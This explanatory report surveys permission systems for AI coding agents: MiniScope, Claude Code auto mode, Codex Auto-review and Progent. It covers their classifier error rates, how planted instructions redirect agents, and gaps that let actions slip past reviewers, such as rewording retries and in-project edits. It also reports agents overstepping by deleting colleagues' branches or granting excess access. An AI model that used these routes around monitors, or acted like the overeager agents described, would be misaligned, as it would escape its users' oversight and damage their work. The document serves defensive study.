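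A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. It also doesn't check whether an action is part of the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can respect every boundary and still do more than the user asked, for example by deleting unfinished work inside the project. Catching the deletion of shared branches would require a checker that can interpret git operations, like the one in the web version of Claude Code. That checker keeps the user's git credentials outside the sandbox and checks that the agent pushes only to the branch configured for the session. Since git treats deleting a branch on a server as a kind of push, this check should also stop an agent from deleting other people's branches.

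### MiniScope

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask about groups of operations instead of individual ones. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents that use online services such as Gmail and Slack. Many services already group their operations into scopes, such as read-only access to mail, which a user sees when connecting an app to an account. MiniScope arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more.

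The agent starts with no permissions. For each request it submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers them. This is harder than it sounds because several scopes may permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the least access overall. MiniScope therefore solves an optimisation problem:

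minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), summed over all scopes v, such that every planned call is permitted by at least one scope with x(v) = 1.

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope permits. Scopes the user has already granted stay selected, so the solver finds only the smallest addition. MiniScope then asks the user whether to allow the new scopes once, for the session, or always, or to refuse them. It keeps the account credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

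Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, with requests written by a language model. They compared its solver with language models that received the same plan and chose the scopes themselves. The commercial models found a minimal set for 70% to 83% of requests and the open-source models for 20% to 34%. The solver supplied the correct answers, so it was bound to score perfectly, but the results still show that a language model asked to apply least privilege often grants too much. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only to read messages but requested access that also allowed changing and deleting them.

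MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time, not counting the time users take to answer prompts. To estimate how often it would prompt users, the researchers had a language model generate three months of Gmail requests and simulated users with different habits. They report that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user. One simulated user, played by a language model instructed to care about security, saw a quarter as many prompts as it would have with a system that prompted for each operation separately. Another always chose "Always allow" and saw prompts only for the first few requests, after which the agent held every permission it had needed.

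No real users took part in MiniScope's evaluation, although its security depends on people answering permission prompts well. In the paper's example attack, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to the mailbox. The user is supposed to notice that this is too much, but she might approve it because she already expects a permission prompt for sending the reply. Anthropic's testers approved far more obvious dangers. MiniScope also does not detect misuse within a granted scope, such as sending a permitted message to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose broad permission groups because asking about each recipient would bring back the fatigue they wanted to avoid.

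### Predicting the user's answer

If people give similar answers to similar requests, a program could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, choosing "always", "never" or one of two options that applied only to that request. Five of the questions included data the task did not need.

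The researchers kept the 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 participants. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, some personal details and stated views on privacy, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The system correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions on questions it had not seen. Always predicting that a person would share would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that. With decisions on one to four earlier queries, it rose to 77.7%.

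The system's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the person had agreed. It was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but if it decided only those, the user would have to decide the rest. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of people and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. The researchers left out every answer that applied only to the present request, so the test excluded the cases in which people were least willing to commit themselves. In a separate study of phone permissions, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), a language model given information about the user's preferences matched the user's decision 70.42% of the time.

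Even a system that predicted users' approval decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary. A system trained on responses to Claude Code's prompts would learn from users who approve 97% of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so it is poor evidence that the user wants the same answer in future. Predictions would be more useful if the system learned from decisions people made carefully, such as rules they considered before starting work.

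### Requiring the person to understand

The AI researcher John Schulman takes the opposite approach in a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He proposes that before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or deciding to fire someone, an AI system must get approval from a person who understands the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The system might first have to teach the person the background, and even quiz them on it. He is concerned about a future in which AI systems run companies and perhaps parts of governments faster than people can follow, but he thinks developers could begin now with assistants that spend money or hand over passwords.

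A quiz would address the failure that Anthropic measured, because someone who approves by reflex could not pass it. Before the agent could delete the branches, the user might have to say which ones contain unmerged work. Nobody could do this dozens of times a day, so the method would need a reliable way to pick out the few actions that warrant a quiz. Schulman expects strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows work down. He thinks the most serious flaw is that regulators might extend the requirement to protect jobs, as he says happened with New York subway conductors, and so lose many of the benefits of AI.

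He presents the idea as preliminary and reports no experiment. His proposal also relies on the model to enforce the restriction on itself, instead of using an enforcement point outside the model. Because the model would write the explanation, a person could believe a false explanation and still pass the quiz on the branches, unless the quiz's answers came from the git server's records.

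## A second model as the approver: Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review

Human reviewers approve most of what an agent proposes, and they catch fewer problems as the permission prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, a second language model answers these prompts in the user's place. A model doesn't get tired or impatient, but it has to infer from text what the user wanted, which the user already knows.

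### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles each tool call in a fixed order, which Anthropic set out when it launched the feature in March 2026.

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules apply first, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode ignores. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, are on a built-in allowlist and run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
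3. Other calls, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It first acts as a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. A call that passes the filter runs. If the filter flags a call, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
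5. If the second decision is also to block, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, not a way around the block.
6. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server would reach the fifth step, the classifier, because deleting a branch takes a shell command. Anthropic says the classifier would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. The agent could then delete the local branches or ask what she meant.

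A separate program scans tool output for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the output. When the agent delegates a task to a subagent, which is another copy of a model, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts. Otherwise the subagent's classifier would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's, and everything in them as authorised. The classifier also reviews what the subagent did before its results go back to the first agent.

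At launch, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit on denials when no user was present. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, the agent now keeps working. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the unattended agent can go on proposing variations. The same documentation describes a stricter rule for technical failures, under which Claude Code denies the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

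### Block rules and consent

For calls that reach the classifier, auto mode combines a blocklist with a consent check. The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. At launch Anthropic supplied more than 20 block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without a basis, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions included installing software packages that the project already lists.

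The classifier works as a blocklist, so an action generally runs if it matches no block rule, but an action in a forbidden category runs only if an exception covers it or the user has asked for it. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

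These block rules are harder to evade than the text-matching rules in Claude Code's settings. They describe effects in ordinary language, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do, however the agent words the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script.

The list still needs constant additions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, documentation from September 2026, records which version of Claude Code introduced each group of rules. One version began blocking changes to a website's address records and merges of code that no person had approved. Soon afterwards, another version began blocking wildcard deletions in shared temporary folders, and another began blocking attempts to disable tests that guard security. By November the list also covered reading the host machine's credentials. Ranum objected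 to this kind of upkeep in antivirus software, although one of these rules covers many more cases than a single virus's signature.

Users can also change the classifier's decisions by what they write. If a user tells the agent not to push, the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. To authorise a blocked action, she has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, she has to name the branch. Her approval normally covers one action. Some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever she writes, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

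A prohibition of this kind lasts only as long as the message containing it remains in the conversation. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, but Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's input, which can remove the message that said not to push.

### Withholding the agent's reasoning

At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, for example by falsely claiming that the user had approved the action or that the agent had created the branch it was trying to delete. Anthropic also removed tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If instructions on a web page cause the agent to send a password file to an outside address, the classifier receives the command but not the page, and nothing in the user's request supports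 the command.

Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. When it added the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. When it removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

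Withholding tool output deprives the classifier of provenance, the record of where a value came from. Suppose the agent lists the branches on the server, reads who created each one and issues a command to delete three of them by name. The classifier receives the three names without the list, so it cannot determine whether the branches belong to the user or whether the agent invented the names. Anthropic accepted this loss to make the classifier more resistant to text planted in tool output.

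Claude Code now gives the classifier some of the missing facts, but still withholds the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs git's status command and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. The agent can't misrepresent these facts because a separate program collects them. The classifier now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. This slightly reopens a channel for influencing the classifier, because whoever writes the file can address the classifier through it.

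Because the classifier does not see the agent's reasoning, it also cannot catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad intention. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement, since each method can catch cases the other misses. A different approach would keep the agent's explanation but convert it into claims that a program can check.

### Error rates at launch

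Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
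|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removed about 95% of the false positives but also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this because a filter that blocked one harmless call in twelve would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to end.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed nine. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 9% to 30%.

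The interval covers only chance variation, and the way Anthropic collected the cases may matter more. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Those are probably also harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter, which tends to make results better than they would be on new cases. The false positive rate comes entirely from Anthropic's employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users.

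### One dangerous call in a thousand

How often auto mode allows a dangerous action depends on how often agents attempt one. Anthropic doesn't publish that rate, so suppose that of every 10,000 calls reaching the classifier, 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. Applying the launch error rates gives the following averages.

| | Dangerous calls that run | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
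|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 | None made |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |

The last column follows from the formula

share correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of calls that are dangerous, m is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.4%, about five of every six blocks would stop something harmless, because harmless calls are so much more common. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, just 2% of blocks would be correct.

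A false positive matters less in auto mode than in an alarm that a person has to answer, because the agent usually only has to retry once, and Anthropic says it usually finds another way to proceed. However, users who learn that most denials are mistaken may start overriding them without reading, which would recreate approval fatigue at a later point. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial.

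Auto mode would reduce the dangerous calls that run from one per 1,000 calls to about one per 5,900. The interval around the 17% miss rate gives a range of roughly one per 3,300 to one per 11,000. At 17%, a company whose agents make a million such calls a month would still have about 170 dangerous actions get through.

Retries could make this worse. If an agent proposed three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier will probably block a second version for the same reason as the first, and the agent has instructions not to try one. But an agent that keeps rewording a command is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes, so there is good reason to limit the number of denials.

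### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review). The agent force-pushed, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as general approval.

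Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies here, except that auto mode's classifier infers a rule from the conversation instead of storing one. Users often request a result without specifying the method. To decide whether the request covers a particular method, the classifier has to judge how much damage the user would accept. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

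The classifier also must assume that the user's messages express what the user wants. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose chosen calls. The researchers first put these instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. When they moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. For a genuine user, consent should mostly work this way. But people paste other people's text into their prompts, as the Anthropic employee did in the exercise with the cloud credentials, and the classifier then treats an outsider's instruction as the user's own.

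### Codex Auto-review

Codex starts with a sandbox in which the agent can read files, edit them in permitted folders and run local commands without review. To do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a blocked network address, the agent has to request approval. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers the request instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the main agent no new permissions.

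The boundary of the Codex sandbox therefore works by default deny. If an agent tries an action that needs access beyond the sandbox, the operating system blocks it until the reviewer approves, even if nobody anticipated that action. The reviewer can still make mistakes, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, such as the deletion of unfinished work in a permitted folder. Deleting branches on a server would require network access and so, in the usual configuration, a request to the reviewer. Claude Code users can combine auto mode with a sandbox, but auto mode doesn't require one.

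OpenAI also made the opposite choice about what the reviewer reads. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can make read-only checks of its own. In the branch example, it could read the list showing who created each branch. It could also read a note planted in that list or a confident but false update from the agent.

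Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer method, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. The user would thus have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

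The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, because users approve dangerous actions too, so 0.9% is not necessarily the false positive rate. The figure is also not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it covers only requests to leave the sandbox. The denials amount to 0.07% of all actions.

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test dangerous actions because real traffic inside OpenAI contained too few. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions when these involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included. The researchers say that the reviewer let most of those extra cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that OpenAI's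 staff often agreed. The lower figure is still the relevant one for readers concerned about deletions.

Codex limits retries more tightly than Claude Code. It interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews, within a single turn. A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still examines that retry. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

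### Anthropic's later evidence

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published several comparisons besides the study in which paid testers missed most planted commands. One used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

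The comparison benefits from using real work, but users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in experience or tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor reasons, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

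Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a more controlled test over two weeks. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the false negative rate fell from 12% to 7%. Facts about the repository evidently helped, which suggests that some of the earlier errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

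Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. The firm used 72 scenarios containing text planted to redirect the agent, and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode.

Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, which would be two out of 2,160 if each of the three models faced every attempt. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the test provides very little evidence about how well its classifier works. By comparison, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review, so OpenAI's reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Claude Code did better as a complete system on these scenarios, but the results are better evidence that Auto-review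 works than that auto mode does.

The comparison has other limitations. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards built into each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model, which should not have given the newer Claude models an advantage.

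### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on the kind of request that led to the deleted branches. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to clean up branches, cancel jobs on a shared computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items a description could match, and whether the work affected a live system. For each prompt, a fixed rule based on the owner, ticket number and environment determined which items the agent could touch. The researchers ran the tests in isolated containers with simulated tools and had another model compare each action with the rule. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

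The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%.

Some of the misses never reached the classifier. The simulated environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary project files, and when the agent could not find the expected command, it edited those files directly. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, so it let through all 51 unauthorised changes made this way. The agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the check.

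How much this gap matters depends on the project. On a real cluster, the job scheduler keeps its own records, so editing a copy in the project wouldn't cancel any jobs. But many companies describe their servers in project files and let automated systems apply any change, so an edit there can have serious effects. Anthropic exempts edits because the user can review them later, but that reason is weaker when another program acts on the file before that review.

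Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. On branch cleanup, where the agent used git commands throughout, it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues found that it tended to flag commands affecting many items and to allow a command that deleted a single branch belonging to a colleague. They suggest that it was judging whether an action looked broad, not whether the user had authority over the target. It had little basis for judging authority, because Anthropic withheld from it the output showing who owned each branch.

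On tasks affecting live systems, the classifier blocked more actions, both rightly and wrongly. Over all actions, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the false negative rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm such actions instead of refusing them. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. That difference is four tasks out of 128 and could easily be chance, since each prompt was run only once.

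### Why the miss rates differ

The classifier's measured false negative rate ranges from 5.7% for synthetic data leaks to 70.3% for ambiguous requests, and much of the difference probably depends on whether its input contains the information needed to judge the action. A command that posts a password file to an unknown address is suspicious in itself, but a command that deletes one named branch looks the same whether the branch belongs to the user or a colleague, and the classifier's input doesn't show who owns it. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions probably fall between these two cases, since most were striking enough for an employee to notice.

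Ji and colleagues also chose difficult cases, placing permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side. They say their rates describe this stress test and don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The difficulty of the cases explains the gap in false positives too, because few harmless calls in ordinary work come so close to a boundary. Nobody has measured how often real requests are as ambiguous as these cases, so the two figures can't be combined into a single rate for everyday use.

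The tests also count different failures. Trajectory Labs counted an attack as successful only if it misled the agent and then got past the reviewer, so its rates also reflect the agent's own resistance. Apollo put the attacks directly into the session records and measured the classifier alone. The versions tested differ too. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier the extra facts about the repository. Those facts cover unsaved work and public destinations but don't include who created a branch, so the error most relevant to the branch deletion may well remain.

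### Where auto mode is the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for its Team plan. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans and those paid for through the API still started in Manual mode. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider, if the user had a recent version and a supported model. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users, many of whom are not programmers.

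Users and administrators can choose another mode. Sessions start in Manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and in runs that a script starts with no user present. Nobody can answer a prompt in those scripted runs, so Claude Code denies any call that would need approval unless a rule or another program permits it, which amounts to default deny.

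Anthropic compares auto mode mainly with what users actually do, which is approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off. At launch, Anthropic said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It tells users to write a deny rule for any prohibition that has to hold however the classifier interprets the conversation.

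## Written rules on tool calls: Progent

Progent checks each tool call an agent makes against written rules, like the deny rules that Anthropic recommends for firm prohibitions. The rules set conditions on the tool's name and arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule permits. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) present Progent as a way to hold agents to least privilege. No language model takes part in the check, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

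### A rule for paying suppliers

Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices. It may pay two known suppliers, whose account numbers are A-1041 and A-2230, and no single payment may exceed $500. In the notation of the paper's first version, the rule could read:

```
allow send_money
when { recipient in ["A-1041", "A-2230"] and amount ≤ 500 }
fallback return "Pay only known suppliers, up to $500."
priority 1
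```

Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions, a fallback for refused calls and a priority. Conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine several with "and", "or" and "not".

The assistant reads an invoice from a paper supplier and proposes to send $320 to A-1041. Progent collects the rules for send_money and checks them in order of priority, with forbid rules ahead of allow rules of the same priority. Here there is only one rule. The account is on the list and the amount is below $500, so Progent passes the call to the bank unchanged.

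The next invoice contains planted text claiming that the paper supplier has changed banks, so the assistant proposes to send $320 to A-7730. The amount is acceptable, but the account isn't on the list, so the rule doesn't permit the call. No other rule covers payments, so Progent refuses the call. It would also refuse if the supplier really had changed banks, and someone would then have to update the list.

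Progent's rules are effective mainly because they can set conditions on a tool call's arguments. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. That defence let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks, because it could only keep a tool or remove it entirely. For example, an assistant that pays invoices has to keep the payment tool, which an attacker could also use.

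After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues mostly used a message that explains the refusal, repeats the user's original request and suggests trying other tools or arguments. In auto mode, each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Under fixed rules, a repeated call is refused again, although the agent may still find a permitted call with the same effect.

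Progent checks only the tool's name and the arguments in the call. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A rule written before the change would still permit the call. The supplier rule doesn't check where the assistant got the account number, which CaMeL would track. The rule would also allow ten payments of $500 in a row.

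### Narrowing and widening the rules

Some tasks can't have exact rules at the start. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple on the basis of past transactions. The agent doesn't yet know Apple's account number, so the first rule has to allow payments to any recipient. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, Progent can narrow the rule to that one account. In another example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack, a workplace messaging service, finds that one employee has posted a link to a blog. To read the blog, the agent needs a permission that nobody could have predicted from the request.

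Progent can use a language model to make both kinds of change. In the first version, the model decides whether a tool call might justify an update without seeing the call's result, so text planted in the result cannot influence that decision. If so, the model then reads the result, where planted text can reach it, and writes new rules.

Narrowing and widening carry different risks when the model gets them wrong. Write C(P) for the set of calls that the rules P permit. An update from P to P′ narrows the rules if

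C(P′) ⊆ C(P),

that is, if the new rules permit nothing that the old ones refused. However many narrowing updates an attacker manages to cause, the agent never gains a call that the original rules refused. The attacker can obstruct the task, for instance by getting a supplier removed from the list. A single widening update, on the other hand, can add the attacker's own account.

The current version of Progent therefore asks for approval only before a change that would expand what the rules permit. To detect such changes, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones would refuse. Lowering the limit from $500 to $300 permits no such call, so it doesn't need approval. Replacing A-2230 with A-7730 does, because it permits calls with A-7730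 that the old rules would refuse, even though the list stays the same length.

### Results with hand-written and generated rules

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data their tools return. In ASB, the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset and try to get the agent to call it. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the generated rules. The table gives the results from the paper's first version, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

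| Test | Who wrote the rules | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | People permitted common read-only tools, and GPT-4o wrote rules for each task | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 7.3% |
| ASB | People, who permitted only trusted tools | 70.3% | 0% |

The 0% follows from the design of the test, because every attack in ASB needs the malicious tool and a list that leaves it out blocks them all. The result of a third experiment, on an agent that queries patient records, also follows from its design. Attackers planted misleading examples in the agent's stored knowledge to make it delete the database, and a hand-written rule against deletion stopped every attempt. After the refusal, the agent rewrote its code and finished the user's task. Hand-written rules give a guarantee in cases like these because the developers knew which operation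 to exclude.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The check took 0.002 seconds per task, but writing and updating the rules increased the average time per task from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds.

The current version of the paper reports lower attack success rates of 1.0% on AgentDojo, down from 39.9% without Progent, and 3.9% on ASB. Some of the difference from the earlier version may come from changes to the AgentDojo test. The researchers removed two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and they corrected the scoring of a third attack, which had counted blocked calls as successes. They argue that anyone able to plant the hotel text could falsify the hotel's information instead, which would fool a person too. This is reasonable, but it is also true that no rule about booking hotels would stop the two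 removed attacks.

In the runs that produced these newer figures, the system approved every widening automatically, as a careless user might. Progent therefore achieved its low rate without a vigilant user. The approval step stopped nothing in those runs, so the result depends largely on the language model proposing few harmful changes.

### Who writes rules for a new task

A developer can write rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on deleting the patient database, but can't list the suppliers for a request that hasn't been made yet. In Progent, people write the general rules, and a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request. The user decides whether to allow any change that would widen the task's rules. Updates change only the task's rules.

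The general rules also need protection from the task's rules. In Progent's first version, a forbid rule overrides an allow rule only if its priority is at least as high, so a company has to give its lasting prohibitions the top priority. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this ordering a formal requirement in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a preprint from a security company. A lower-level policy may add conditions to the root policy but may never remove or reinterpret the ones already there. A task's rules could then lower the company's $500 limit to $320 but couldn't raise it.

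In *AgentSpec* (2025), people write the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition (called a predicate) and an enforcement step. For the supplier assistant, the trigger could be a payment, the condition an amount above $500, and the enforcement step a request for the user's confirmation. The step could instead make the agent re-examine its action, but this is weaker because it returns the decision to the model. The developers applied the language to code execution, robots and autonomous driving, where people can name many hazards in advance. A rule has no effect until its trigger occurs, so an action that no trigger covers would presumably go ahead. AgentSpec therefore depends on the foresight of the people who write its rules, much as a blocklist does. Zhou and Zhang add that its rules can express a requirement only if the system has suitable conditions for it and can observe the relevant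 facts.

In Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a generator writes a new policy for every request. The generator receives the request, the tools' documentation, and context that the developer has marked as trusted. A separate program then checks each action against the policy without using a model. If the program refuses an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can propose a different action or ask the user to confirm.

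Progent's updating model reads the results of tool calls, while Conseca's generator works from trusted context. That context could include the company's own supplier list but not an invoice that arrived by email, so text planted in the invoice could not directly influence the policy. However, the policy also couldn't take account of anything useful in the invoice, such as a genuine change of bank, which would have to go to the user.

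### When a generated rule is wrong

A generated rule that is too narrow is usually easy to notice because the agent can't finish the task. With rules written by GPT-4o and no updates, Progent's Slack agent completed 61.9% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Allowing updates raised this to 90.5%, so more than a quarter of the tasks depended on permissions that the model had not derived from the request alone.

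There is no such sign when a rule is too broad. Some requests in the banking tests contained few specifics, so GPT-4o wrote loose rules for them. Without updates, 9.7% of attacks on the banking agent succeeded, and updates that narrowed the rules reduced this to 2.8%. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues thought that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Progent enforced the resulting rules exactly as written, so it allowed any attack they permitted.

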